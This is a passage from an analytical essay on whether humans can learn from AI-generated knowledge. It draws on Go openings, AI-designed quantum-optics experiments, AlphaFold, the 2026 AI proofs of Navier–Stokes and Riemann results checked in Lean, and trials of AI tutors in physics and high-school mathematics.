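Players may have kept the plan because the machines mostly chose it too. Later programs learned Go without any human games and still came to play openings that people already preferred. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a related finding from replaying 300 years of games. Over that period, human players' moves increasingly matched those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, and the agreement rose steeply from 2017. The steep rise probably reflects learning from programs, but players had no program to copy for most of those 300 years.

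This makes Go a favourable case for the optimistic inference. Professionals already had most of the ideas they needed, as did the grandmasters in the chess study. Beheim thinks AlphaGo's play would have been revolutionary to players in 1916 and totally alien to those of the feudal era. People in a field whose concepts are further from the machine's might need much longer to learn from it.

### Copying and understanding

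A player can improve by remembering a program's moves or by understanding the reasons for them. Early positions recur often enough to memorise, but by the middle of the game almost every position is new. Players who merely copied the program should therefore improve only in the opening, while those who understood its ideas should also improve somewhat in later play.

In the 2020 study, nearly all the improvement came in the first 50 moves. Between moves 51 and 140, the gap after Leela Zero's release was about the same as before AlphaGo. *How Go players disempower themselves to AI*, an essay by a Go teacher, takes this pattern as a sign of memorisation. The teacher also analysed data that researchers had used to argue that players have become stronger, and found no improvement after move 60. The teacher says there is no evidence that players keep up the higher standard once a game leaves the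 lines they have learned.

The flat result in the middle game is less conclusive than it looks. Shin and colleagues suggest that middle-game positions may be too complex and too varied to offer many general principles. A reader of the essay similarly proposed that the opening may just be where AI has produced the most that people can use.

The measure could also miss some improvement. A mistake reduces a player's winning chances more in a close game than in one that is nearly decided. If both players now open better, more games will still be close at move 60, and the same mistake will produce a bigger gap than it used to. Better opponents also set harder problems. Players could therefore have become stronger in the middle game while their average gap stayed the same.

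Choi and colleagues found that professionals also now spend less time on the corner patterns and more on the later, unpredictable part of the game. Their quick play in a corner suggests recall, but people can understand what they recall, just as a physicist can understand a familiar formula without deriving it again every time.

The strongest professionals changed the most. In 2021 the ten most common patterns made up 66.8% of the patterns that players in the top tenth of the rankings began, compared with 52.6% for the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues argue that this is because AI "does not explain", so only very skilled players can work out why a pattern is good and how to continue from it. That is plausible, but top players also have more prize money at stake and may simply memorise more. We can't tell from their choice of patterns which explanation is right.

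Novelty doesn't distinguish copying from understanding either. The first player to use an unusual move in a professional game gets credit for novelty, whether they prepared it at home with a program or invented it at the board.

Players' accounts suggest that they copy AI, at least in training. *AI Is Rewiring How the World's Best Go Players Think*, a February 2026 feature in MIT Technology Review, reports that top players try to reproduce AI's moves as closely as possible even when its thinking "remains mysterious to them". The Go teacher saw something similar among amateurs at an online school, where about half of the students used AI in at least one practice game and about one in ten used it habitually. Many felt that they were still thinking for themselves and improving. A reader of the essay explained this illusion by comparing it to mathematics, where checking a proof is usually far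 easier than finding one. Similarly, a move can look obvious once the program has shown it, even to someone who would never have found it.

However, professionals now teach these ideas. Beheim mentions books such as *How to Play Go the AI Way!* and *Fuseki Revolution* (fuseki is the Japanese word for the opening). A player who learns a new corner pattern from such a book has learned it from a person, as the third test of absorption requires. The reasons given in these books may be wrong, since a professional can come up with a sensible explanation for a move that the program chose on other grounds.

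A more direct test would use games in which an opponent leaves the standard sequence with a weaker move. A player who understands the sequence should know how to punish the mistake, which memorising the sequence alone doesn't teach. Researchers could compare professionals' replies before and after 2017 in equally difficult positions, leaving out positions the players had probably studied with a program. Better replies after 2017 would be good evidence that players had learned the reasons behind the moves.

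Players now clearly meet the first test of absorption for openings, since they make better moves in real games. The evidence that they can apply the ideas in unfamiliar positions is weak.

### A quantum-optics design that people could reuse

Mario Krenn, a physicist, writes programs that design experiments for quantum optics, the study of how single particles of light (photons) behave. He reports in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026) that the programs have found set-ups that no human physicist could find, and that laboratories have built many of them. One design, from 2017, led to a new way of entangling photons.

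Photons are entangled when their measured properties are linked in a way that describing each photon separately cannot explain. Experiments that entangle photons usually use a crystal that occasionally turns one laser photon into a pair. In the 2017 approach, several crystals send their pairs along shared paths, so nobody can tell which crystals produced the photons that arrive.

In a version with four crystals and four paths, for example, each photon carries a value of 0 or 1. These values could stand for horizontal and vertical polarisation, the direction in which the light wave vibrates.

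| Crystal | Paths of its two photons | Value of both photons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a and b | 0 |
| 2 | c and d | 0 |
| 3 | a and c | 1 |
| 4 | b and d | 1 |

The experimenters keep only the runs in which exactly one photon arrives on each path. That takes two pairs. Crystals 1 and 2 can supply them, and so can crystals 3 and 4. Any other combination puts two photons on one path and leaves another path empty. Because the paths overlap perfectly, nothing about the photons reveals which two crystals fired. Quantum theory then adds the two possibilities together:

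(|0000⟩ + |1111⟩) / √2

The four digits are the values of the photons on paths a, b, c and d, and dividing by √2 makes the probabilities add up to 1. Measuring one photon gives 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the other three then always match it. The entanglement comes entirely from the overlap of the paths, since no crystal here produces an entangled pair.

To turn this design into a reusable idea, people had to find a description that leaves out the details of the apparatus. In this description, each path is a dot and each crystal is a line between two dots. One photon arrives on every path exactly when the lines for the crystals that fire touch every dot once. This rule shows what a change to the experiment will do. For example, adding a crystal for paths a and d, and another for b and c, gives one more way to touch every dot once. If the photons from these new crystals carry a third value,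 2, the state gains the term |2222⟩. Polarisation has only two values, so the experimenters would have to use a different property of the light, but the drawing stays the same.

This passes the test that Krenn and colleagues took from de Regt and Dieks, because a physicist can recognise the consequence without an exact calculation. A student can also learn the rule from a drawing, without a computer.

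### From weeks to immediate recognition

According to Krenn and Champion, it usually takes weeks to understand the physics behind a design produced by a computer. Around 2019, Krenn's group began looking for a faster way, and de Regt's work persuaded them to aim for solutions that people could apply to other problems. The resulting algorithm, Theseus, which they introduced in 2021, represents experiments as graphs, which are drawings of dots and lines, and removes whatever a solution doesn't need. People can usually understand what remains right away.

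In one case, the group asked Theseus for a way to produce heralded entanglement, in which a separate signal shows that the entangled photons are ready. They asked only about qubits, which have two basic states, but when they saw the answer, they immediately recognised why it worked and extended it to systems with more than two. They still use generalisations of Theseus for most of their design work in quantum optics.

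This is better evidence for the optimistic inference than most of the Go data, because the physicists explained the design and then used the explanation on a problem the computer hadn't solved. Like Born and Beltrami, they translated something strange into a familiar kind of mathematics, and after that each new design took much less time to understand. In the backlog model, this increased *b*, the number of concepts people can absorb in a year.

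The case is favourable in other ways, though, because a design is an explicit plan made of parts physicists already know, and it follows laws they already accept. People worked out why the design worked by studying the output, without extracting anything from a network's activations. The program may not have contained the concept at all, since a search can find an effective arrangement without representing the reason. The episode therefore provides little evidence about microscope AI, which needs people to understand what a model has learned internally.

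Krenn and Champion also argue that whenever a machine answers a question that people can't, its solution "must contain new ideas and tricks" for them to learn, but this doesn't follow. A program could design a better detector by adjusting a thousand settings together, each for a slightly different reason. The detector would work, but it might contain no trick that anyone could use elsewhere, and simplifying the design would help only if there were a simple idea behind it.

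### AlphaFold and use without absorption

AlphaFold shows that people can use a machine's knowledge on a large scale without absorbing it. It predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks, and biologists use its predictions widely. Yet Brinkmann and colleagues classify its discoveries as "unlearnable", because the discoveries haven't become new human intuitions the way AlphaGo's did.

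They present this as a judgement, not a test result, and it depends on what counts as the discovery. A biologist who examines a predicted structure may see that a mutation blocks the site where a drug would attach. The biologist can explain this to a colleague, and neither of them then needs AlphaFold to understand it. People learn such facts from individual predictions, but they don't learn AlphaFold's way of getting from a sequence to a shape.

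Some parts of that method may be learnable, since some features of the protein model ESM-2 match concepts that biologists already have. But finding familiar concepts in a model doesn't show that people can learn new ones from it. The claim by Brinkmann and colleagues would be easy to test. Structural biologists could predict the shapes of unfamiliar proteins without the program, and researchers could check whether those who had used it for years did better than equally experienced colleagues who hadn't.

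Biologists have little reason to spend years learning that skill while the program is available, so they might do badly on such a test even if the skill is learnable. Go professionals have more reason to learn, because they must play tournaments without help. This difference in incentives may explain some of the contrast between AlphaFold and AlphaGo.

Using something without understanding it isn't new in science. Carter points out that millions of people have taken the diabetes drug metformin for over 70 years, although nobody fully understands how it works. But metformin came out of a long series of experiments by human researchers, who knew what they had tried at each stage. Carter worries that machine discoveries will lack such a history, and that there will be so many of them that many are never used.

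### Training tools and missing failures

In 2017, Go professionals gained both a source of new ideas and software that could find the mistakes in any game within minutes, on demand. Most players had never had such detailed feedback, so it would have helped them even if it reflected only what the best humans already knew. We therefore can't tell from records of better moves how much players gained from this feedback and how much from learning superhuman concepts.

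Beheim found that openings had been changing faster since the arrival of the internet, well before AlphaGo, as players gained access to game databases and to opponents all over the world. Choi and colleagues have no comparison group and rely on the stability of the corner patterns before 2017. The abrupt change makes AI a convincing cause of the new patterns, but it can't show how much the players understood.

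Researchers could have compared human-level and superhuman coaching by giving similar players one or the other. That experiment is no longer possible with professionals who have trained with superhuman programs for years, but it may still be possible with beginners.

In science, as in the historical cases, the main difficulty is that successes are easier to find than failures. A physicist who understands a computer's design can publish the idea, but one who gives up after three months usually has nothing to report. Krenn's estimate of weeks can likewise cover only designs that somebody eventually understood, because a design nobody has understood has no finishing time. The typical time could still be a few weeks even if one design in ten stays obscure.

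### Years in Go and weeks in optics

Decision quality in professional Go levelled off about three years after AlphaGo's victory, and most of the improvement came in the two years after free programs appeared. In optics, a few specialists took weeks to understand one design. The Go figure is the time a whole profession took to change its habits across many kinds of position, while the optics figure is the time the first people took to understand a single idea.

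At four weeks per design, a physicist who did nothing else could study about 12 designs a year. Passing the ideas on takes longer. Theseus, which made such ideas routine for Krenn's own group, came four years after the 2017 design, and other laboratories then had to learn the method too. On that timescale, physicists in optics don't seem to learn from machines much faster than Go players do.

Go players and physicists both learned from machines quickly compared with the roughly 40 years that non-Euclidean geometry took to gain acceptance. Go players could check a new idea against the program at once, and physicists could test a design by calculation or in the laboratory, so neither group had to wait for a proof like Beltrami's to remove their doubts. But both groups were learning small additions to subjects they had already mastered. Neither case shows how long people would need to learn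 a concept that depends on several other ideas they don't yet have.

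## Mathematics in 2026: proofs that arrive before understanding

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems produced proofs of some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, which gave mathematicians a harder task than the Go players and optics researchers had faced. This is the closest yet to a real test of the optimistic inference, because every theorem has an exact statement and every proof is a derivation, and researchers who study a trained network usually have neither. If mathematicians still can't absorb the new results, the obstacle must be something other than a missing statement or derivation.

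But the proofs are only indirect evidence about microscope AI, because a model's written proof may differ from how it found the result, just as Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added numbers differed from the method it used.

### What a Lean check establishes

Most of the biggest claims of 2026 came with a version of the proof written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check it. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks that each step follows by fixed logical rules from earlier steps or from axioms. Lean has three standard axioms, one of which allows a proof to use an element chosen from any nonempty collection.

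Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives two reasons to trust one program's check of another's work, even though this may seem circular. The kernel follows rules literally, unlike a language model, and programmers have written versions of it in several languages, so the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them.

The kernel doesn't check whether a theorem means what its author claims. Suppose someone wants to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly defines "prime" as "odd number". The proof is then one line, since n = 1 + (n − 1) and both terms are odd, and Lean accepts it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that, in real cases, Lean confirms the claim at the top of the file, but people have to confirm that this claim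 is the famous problem. They can usually do this without reading the proof, because the statement and its definitions are much shorter.

A successful check in Lean removes the kind of doubt that held up Mochizuki's readers. People then know that every step is valid, but they may have no idea what most of the steps are for.

### A forced version of the Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow:

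∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, with ∇ · u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν measures how thick the fluid is, and f is an outside force, such as stirring. The first equation is Newton's law of motion for a small piece of fluid, and the second means the fluid can't be compressed. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth. Under the official rules, someone trying to prove the answer is no may use a smooth force f to make the flow break down.

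In September 2026 OpenAI announced a result about a fluid under an external force f, which Hindustan Times calls a forced version of the problem. The result doesn't settle what happens when f = 0, meaning no external force acts on the fluid. On the same day, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted papers on the breakdown of related fluid equations under a smooth force.

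According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, OpenAI ran about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 years of work for one person at 2,000 hours a year. The agents produced around 130 billion tokens, and the manuscript has 166 pages. Assuming 1,000 tokens per page, that is about one token in the manuscript for every 800,000 the agents produced. Much of the rest was presumably failed attempts, which can help people see why the successful approach works.

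The Lean version compiled, and mathematicians generally accepted the result, but they had trouble learning anything from it. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said the paper doesn't explain which parts are important, which are routine, and how the idea connects to other subjects. He expected it to help the field after "some serious re-writing".

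Buckmaster called the paper terribly written. He isn't a neutral critic, because he had been racing OpenAI to the result and suspects that it knew more about his approach than it admits. OpenAI denies using his and Alpöge's prompts or proofs. But Buckmaster was also unhappy with his own paper, which relied heavily on AI and which he published in a hurry because of OpenAI's announcement. He said its introduction, at least, had all the key ideas.

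The race may explain much of the bad writing. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) observes that mathematicians now use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up in a way others can follow. Previously, an author who wanted credit had to persuade other experts, which required at least some explanation.

### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. The newsletter Understanding AI counted 706 significant results, and The Next Web reported 722 papers. Both could be right, since one result can take more than one paper and some papers may contain nothing significant, but this is a guess.

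According to Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article, experts found impressive work among the papers but also errors and unreadable texts. One person with a computer can now verify a large body of new mathematics without understanding any of it. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) describes doing this by downloading every Lean proof in the release and checking that it was internally consistent.

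One of the papers deals with a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem about which features of a geometric space come from polynomial equations. The Financial Times spoke to Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London whose research depended on it. Mamrov (2026) reports in *Математики не смогли понять доказательства теорем века от ИИ* that the result spared Kim some technical difficulties, but nobody had yet confirmed the proof. In late November, Kim still didn't know whether anyone understood it.

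Mathematicians have always used theorems whose proofs they haven't read. Until recently they could assume that somebody, at least the author, understood the proof and could explain it. Kim can't assume that. He can use the theorem in new work, but he can't explain why it holds, so he hasn't absorbed it.

One specialist spending a month on each of 706 results would need 59 years, but 706 specialists could finish in a month. In the backlog model, mathematicians could clear these results if enough of them chose to, so the number of papers is not the main obstacle. Many may choose not to do this work, because careers in mathematics depend on proving new theorems rather than explaining theorems proved by machines.

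Some mathematicians are happy with the new tools. Marcus du Sautoy told the Financial Times that AI had helped him settle a conjecture he had worked on for 40 years, and that without it he would probably have died not knowing the answer.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about the function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The sum makes sense when the real part of s is above 1, and mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to other complex numbers. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2.

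This is equivalent to a limit on how unevenly the primes can be spread. Gauss had found a good estimate, li(x), for π(x), the number of primes up to x. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then for every x from 2,657 upwards

|π(x) − li(x)| < √x · ln x / 8π

*Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) gives Gauss's estimate of the number of primes up to a million as about 78,627. The actual number is 78,498, so the error is 129, within the limit of about 550 that the formula allows. Computers can confirm individual cases like this one, but only a proof can cover every x.

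On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had found a proof. His note says that the method also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers a family of similar functions. He published the proof only as Lean code, without an ordinary paper. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the code has 175,187 files and about 17 million lines.

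Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, finished checking the code the next day. He compiled every file, listed the axioms the theorems depend on, and ran the whole proof through Lean's kernel again and then through a second, independently written kernel. He found no errors and no axioms beyond Lean's standard three. He also published the five main theorems as they appear in Lean and explained why they express the Riemann hypothesis and its generalisation, something a kernel can't check. Two Lean organisations announced their "full confidence" in the proof on the same day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

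The Clay Institute will take longer to decide on a prize. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains that a solution must first appear in a suitable publication, be generally accepted by mathematicians, and then wait at least two years.

### An old method with a missing part

Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of a proof that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969. Stepanov worked in a simpler setting, where the task is to count the solutions of a polynomial equation in a finite number system. His method is to build a second polynomial that has every solution as a root many times over. A polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, counting repetitions. If there are N solutions and each counts m times, then

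N · m ≤ d, so N ≤ d/m

With d = 100 and m = 5, for example, there can be at most 20 solutions, and the bound gets lower as each root repeats more often.

Mathematicians detect repeated roots with calculus, because a polynomial's rate of change is also zero at a repeated root. They had no good equivalent for whole numbers, which have no rate of change. Alpöge's substitute is a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. For a sum over primes and their powers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, or 1,000 lifts when X is a million. Alpöge expected that detail to astonish his colleagues.

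He admits that he doesn't yet understand everything in the proof. He writes that he presented it before having "mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics", and that he has little command of some functions it uses. On the parts where Claude was the expert, he paraphrases a machine-written summary that "might make zero sense". Heisenberg also published a theory that he couldn't fully explain, but he had done the calculations himself.

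### How long one reading takes

Suppose that someone reads Alpöge's code at ten seconds a line for 2,000 hours a year. One reading takes

17,000,000 × 10 seconds = 170,000,000 seconds ≈ 47,200 hours ≈ 24 years

This would be most of a career, and the reader might still not understand the proof. But the size of the code is a poor guide to the size of the idea. Alpöge's note mentions a written version of more than 250,000 pages. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), he later said that this was a joke and acknowledged that the code contains a lot of unnecessary material.

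ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* describes an analysis by the volunteer project rh-trim, which found that the final argument accounts for only 6.6% of the code. The rest builds the tools for it, including many established theories that nobody had added to Lean's library. A number theorist who already knows those theories could skip most of the 17 million lines. Reading the remaining 1.1 million at the same pace would take about 19 months.

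Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two much shorter versions written by Claude. The next table compares them with other texts, allowing ten seconds for a line of code and an hour for a page of mathematics.

| Text | Length | Time for one reading |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's Lean proof | 17 million lines | 24 years |
| Sernau's readable version | 300,000 lines | 5 months |
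| Sernau's compact version | 76,000 lines | 5 weeks |
| Alessandro Masullo's draft | 900 pages | 5 months |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes manuscript | 166 pages | 4 weeks |

Masullo wrote a rival draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI. Understanding AI reports that he had shared it with other mathematicians months earlier, and that Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced it hours after Alpöge's proof. Masullo says it is incomplete and he released it early because of Alpöge. If the gaps can be filled, at least one person will understand a proof of the hypothesis from beginning to end. People write very long proofs too, and reading this one would take about as long as reading Sernau's more readable code.

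### Attempts to shorten and explain the proof

Volunteers first tried to shorten Alpöge's code by deleting everything that the final theorems didn't use. That could remove at most about 8% of it, and the trimmed version never compiled. Sernau had more success by replacing each defined term with its full definition. This produced one long proof in which he and Claude could see repetitions that had been spread across separate files. They simplified the proof and then reintroduced definitions. In some places they also found a different argument.

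The compact version is more than 200 times shorter than the original, and Rubinstein and Andrew Sutherland of MIT both confirmed that it passes the checks. Sernau released it without a paper, before any mathematician had read it through. The estimated reading time fell from 24 years to five weeks because so much of the original was padding, so the drop doesn't measure how much anyone has learned. The estimate also allows ten seconds per line, which may be far too little for lines that Claude has made as dense as possible.

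Other mathematicians are trying to turn the code into ordinary mathematics. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, Rubinstein explains the basic argument in 15 steps, and one of the central ideas is a conflict between divisibility and size. In a simple case, a whole number divisible by a million is either zero or at least a million away from zero, so if another argument shows that it is closer than that, it must be zero. The proof builds far more complicated objects, but the simple case shows what they are for.

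Rubinstein's longer guide, written with the help of three AI systems, has 265 pages. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality about a weighted sum over powers of primes, then reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical terms, none of which it proves outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) builds on this work and gives a short derivation, but Holtz says she doesn't derive the key arithmetic bound. In both accounts, readers can follow the argument up to the hard estimate but have to rely on Lean for the estimate itself.

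Two write-ups of 1,687 and 1,155 pages follow the whole argument in mathematical language, but AI did much of the writing and nobody independent has fully reviewed them. Root.cz also reports that Axiom Math claims to have extended the method to a wider family of zeta functions, with a Lean proof that assumes three outside results. Extending a method is normally good evidence of understanding it, because it shows that someone can use the method in new cases. That evidence is weaker now that a model may do the extending.

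Still, these achievements took less than two weeks. Physicists needed months to get from Heisenberg's paper to a version most of them could use, and they had far fewer pages to work through.

### Whether long proofs become short

Mathematicians have had computer-assisted proofs for fifty years. The oldest famous example is the proof of the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions with a common border match.

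The proof supposes that some maps need five colours and considers one with as few regions as possible. If a region in this map had only three neighbours, we could shrink it away, and the smaller map would need only four colours. The three neighbours would use at most three of them, leaving a fourth for the missing region. So the smallest map that needs five colours can't contain a region with three neighbours. Mathematicians call such a pattern reducible. The proof needs an unavoidable list of reducible patterns, meaning that every map contains at least one of them.

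A counting argument provides a start. If exactly three regions meet at every corner of the map, including the outside as a region, then adding up 6 − n over all regions, where n is the number of neighbours, gives

Σ (6 − n) = 12

The sum is positive, so some region has five neighbours or fewer. Regions with up to four neighbours are reducible, but a single region with five isn't, so mathematicians had to look at larger patterns around it. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken found an unavoidable list of more than a thousand patterns and used a computer to show that each was reducible. Twenty years later, Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas shortened the list to 633, but checking them still takes a computer. In 2005 Georges Gonthier confirmed the proof with Coq, a program similar to Lean.

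The Kepler conjecture has a similar history. It states that equal balls can fill at most π/√18, or about 74%, of space, the density of a grocer's pile of oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, with about 250 pages of text and a large amount of computer calculation. After years of work, the referees were 99% certain it was correct but couldn't check all of it. Hales then led a project that produced a complete formal proof in 2014, which removed the doubt, but the proof was still long.

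Another case, in the simpler setting where Stepanov worked, went much better. André Weil proved the counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis there in the 1940s, but he had to rebuild the foundations of algebraic geometry to do it. Stepanov's method of repeated roots needed much less machinery, and in 1973 Enrico Bombieri used it to prove the same result in only a few pages.

The difference seems to be why each proof is long. Appel and Haken's proof treats many cases separately, and nobody has found one reason that covers them all. Weil needed a large theory for his, but Stepanov later found a way to do without most of it. If the Riemann proof is more like Weil's, people can hope for a short version. Alpöge expects one soon. The size of Sernau's cut suggests he may be right, though it could also just mean that the first version was much longer than necessary.

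### Bad writing, length and new concepts

Mathematicians' complaints about the 2026 proofs have several causes, and some would be much easier to fix than others.

Bad writing is the main problem with the Navier–Stokes manuscript. An expert could get through its 166 pages in about a month, so length can't be the main obstacle to learning from it. A good introduction would answer Gómez-Serrano's questions. Radziwiłł's half-page summary of another OpenAI proof also suggests that better writing can help a lot. Alpöge's code had the same defect in an extreme form, since only one of its roughly 175,000 files contained any comments.

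Length is a separate problem, and Lean makes it look worse than it is because it requires steps that mathematicians would leave out. Even a well-understood proof becomes enormous. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, with people contributing only the one-line statement of the goal and occasional comments. Number theorists don't need to read that code to understand the argument, because they learned it from papers and lectures after Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s. The Riemann proof, by contrast, appeared first as code, without a paper.

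A proof can also be easy to check without explaining why the result holds. When Alpöge used AI to resolve the Jacobian conjecture, a problem about reversing systems of polynomials, Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago told Fortune (2026) that one could check the result but that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story". More readable code wouldn't solve this, because somebody has to find the explanation first.

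New concepts are the hardest part to judge, but they needn't make a proof hard to learn. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes a theorem of his own whose proof takes only a few pages once the reader has the right definitions. The definitions were even easier than the proof, although developing the paper had exhausted him. Concepts like these are hard to find but easy to learn, and they shorten proofs, as Gödel's speed-up theorem would lead one to expect. An AI system that found such concepts would be a very good source to learn from.

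It isn't clear whether the 2026 proofs contain any new concepts. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told Hindustan Times that an October proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker result, combined many things people had already toyed with. The November proof first struck him as completely different. Alpöge sees in it a new use of Stepanov's idea, with tools from several established theories. These views can both be right, because established tools can be used in new ways. In the March conversation with Patel, Tao expected a proof to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. On the evidence so far, it looks more like a connection, which should be easier for people to absorb.

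### Abundant proofs and scarce understanding

Tao is the best-known mathematician to argue that the field now has the wrong priorities. In his lecture to the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, which McBurnett quotes, he asked colleagues to put less emphasis on proving things first and more on "proof digestion", by which he means explaining, refereeing and publishing results, and finding each theorem "its right proof rather than its first proof". In *Math 2.0*, a summary of an October talk at Caltech, Tao (2026) blames the present situation on too much emphasis on having AI solve open problems. He would like AI to support the community of mathematicians and the role of understanding in applying mathematics to the world.

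The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes him as saying, more bluntly, that people had learned "almost nothing mathematically" from what the AI companies did, and as comparing it to strip-mining, which takes everything valuable and leaves the land barren. He worries that people will lose what they learn by working on open problems. Someone who fails to prove a theorem for ten years may develop useful theory along the way, but fewer people will try once a machine has the answer.

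Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, made a similar argument in a statement on 11 September, which described "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. According to Argumenty i Fakty's *Математики оказались в сложном положении из-за ИИ*, they see solving problems as a way to reach conceptual understanding, not an end in itself. Vedomosti reports that they also said ideas from AI will never fully come to life unless trained mathematicians develop them and make them part of the subject, and that mathematicians could stop passing knowledge on to one another. This last concern is close to the third test of absorption, teaching a concept without the machine.

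De Toffoli and Duede (2026) go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, claiming that an argument must be intelligible to people to count as a proof. Accepting this view would change what we call Alpöge's result but not how hard it is to learn. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London described the practical problem better when he said that, for the moment, "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

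Ana Caraiani, Buzzard's colleague and Kim's supervisor, is more hopeful. She told the Financial Times that the Riemann proof is in many ways a victory for human mathematics, because it relies on the beautiful structures that people have built. The volunteers' analysis supports her. Much of the code consists of established theory, so number theorists who want to understand the proof already know much of what it depends on. But Caraiani doesn't think the answer is enough without knowing why it is true, and she warns that AI companies could take control of mathematics and make access to it unequal.

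Her point is about whether people can learn the proof, while Tao's is mostly about whether they will. The evidence from 2026 is fairly encouraging about whether they can. The theorems have short statements, Lean has removed most of the doubt about their truth, and mathematicians partially explained the hardest one within days. Non-Euclidean geometry won acceptance slowly, so we shouldn't conclude much from what mathematicians hadn't understood by early December.

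The answer to Tao's question depends on incentives and speed. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, thinks a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that people understood would be "something like a Rosetta Stone" between branches of mathematics, which gives many number theorists a strong reason to work on understanding this one. Few of the hundreds of October results offer such a reward. New results also arrive before people have finished working through the earlier ones. In October Tao guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, and it came the following month. On the day Alpöge announced it, he and Buckmaster announced a stronger result on Navier–Stokes, about eleven weeks after OpenAI's agents had started work on the first Navier–Stokes result.

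## Trials and proposals for using AI as the teacher

In 2026, new proofs reached mathematicians faster than anyone could explain them. The best reply to the worry that explanation can't keep up is that earlier conceptual revolutions had very few teachers. Feynman diagrams, for example, spread mainly from person to person. A machine that has a concept might explain it directly to every learner.

An AI tutor could spread an idea much faster than human teachers. Suppose one person understands the idea, and everyone who understands it teaches two others each year. The number who understand it triples every year and takes more than eight years to reach 10,000. An AI tutor that can hold 10,000 conversations at once could start teaching that many people on the first day, though they would still have to do the learning.

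Using AI as the teacher works only if models can teach well and can teach ideas that no person has explained before. Researchers have tested how well AI tutors teach, but only with material that people already understood.

### Trials of AI tutors

The most favourable result comes from a physics course at Harvard. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin and colleagues (2025) had 194 undergraduates study surface tension and fluid flow over two consecutive weeks, learning one topic from an AI tutor and the other in class. The class was a demanding comparison because it used active learning, in which students work on problems together and the lecturer gives feedback.

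The Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site, reports median scores on a five-point test of 4.5 with the tutor and 3.6 in class, and an effect of 0.73 to 1.3 standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely scores spread. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning: a re-analysis* (2026) quotes the original paper's claim that the median gain with the tutor was "over double" the gain in class. The baseline score was 2.75, so the gains were about 1.75 and 0.85 points. A difference of 0.9 points on a short test is a good result against a good class, though it sounds less dramatic than doubling.

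However, much of the teaching skill came from a person. KQED reports that Kestin gave the tutor the same activities and feedback notes he had prepared for his class. He also instructed it to make students try a problem before it revealed the answer.

How the AI is instructed seems to matter a lot. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey. It covered about fifty classrooms and four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with only notes and a textbook. Another also had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which used teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

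An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that pupils did 48% better in practice with GPT Base and 127% better with GPT Tutor. When the AI was no longer available, those who had used GPT Base did 17% worse than pupils who had never had it. GPT Tutor largely removed this harm. If pupils without AI score 40 out of 100 both times, a figure chosen only for illustration, the results look like this:

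| | Practice | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook only | 40 | 40 |
| GPT Base | 59 | 33 |
| GPT Tutor | 91 | about 40 |

The pupils with GPT Tutor did much better during practice than those who used only books, but the two groups ended up at about the same level. How well someone performs with an AI's help is therefore a poor measure of what they have learned. Bastani and colleagues think pupils used GPT Base as a "crutch".

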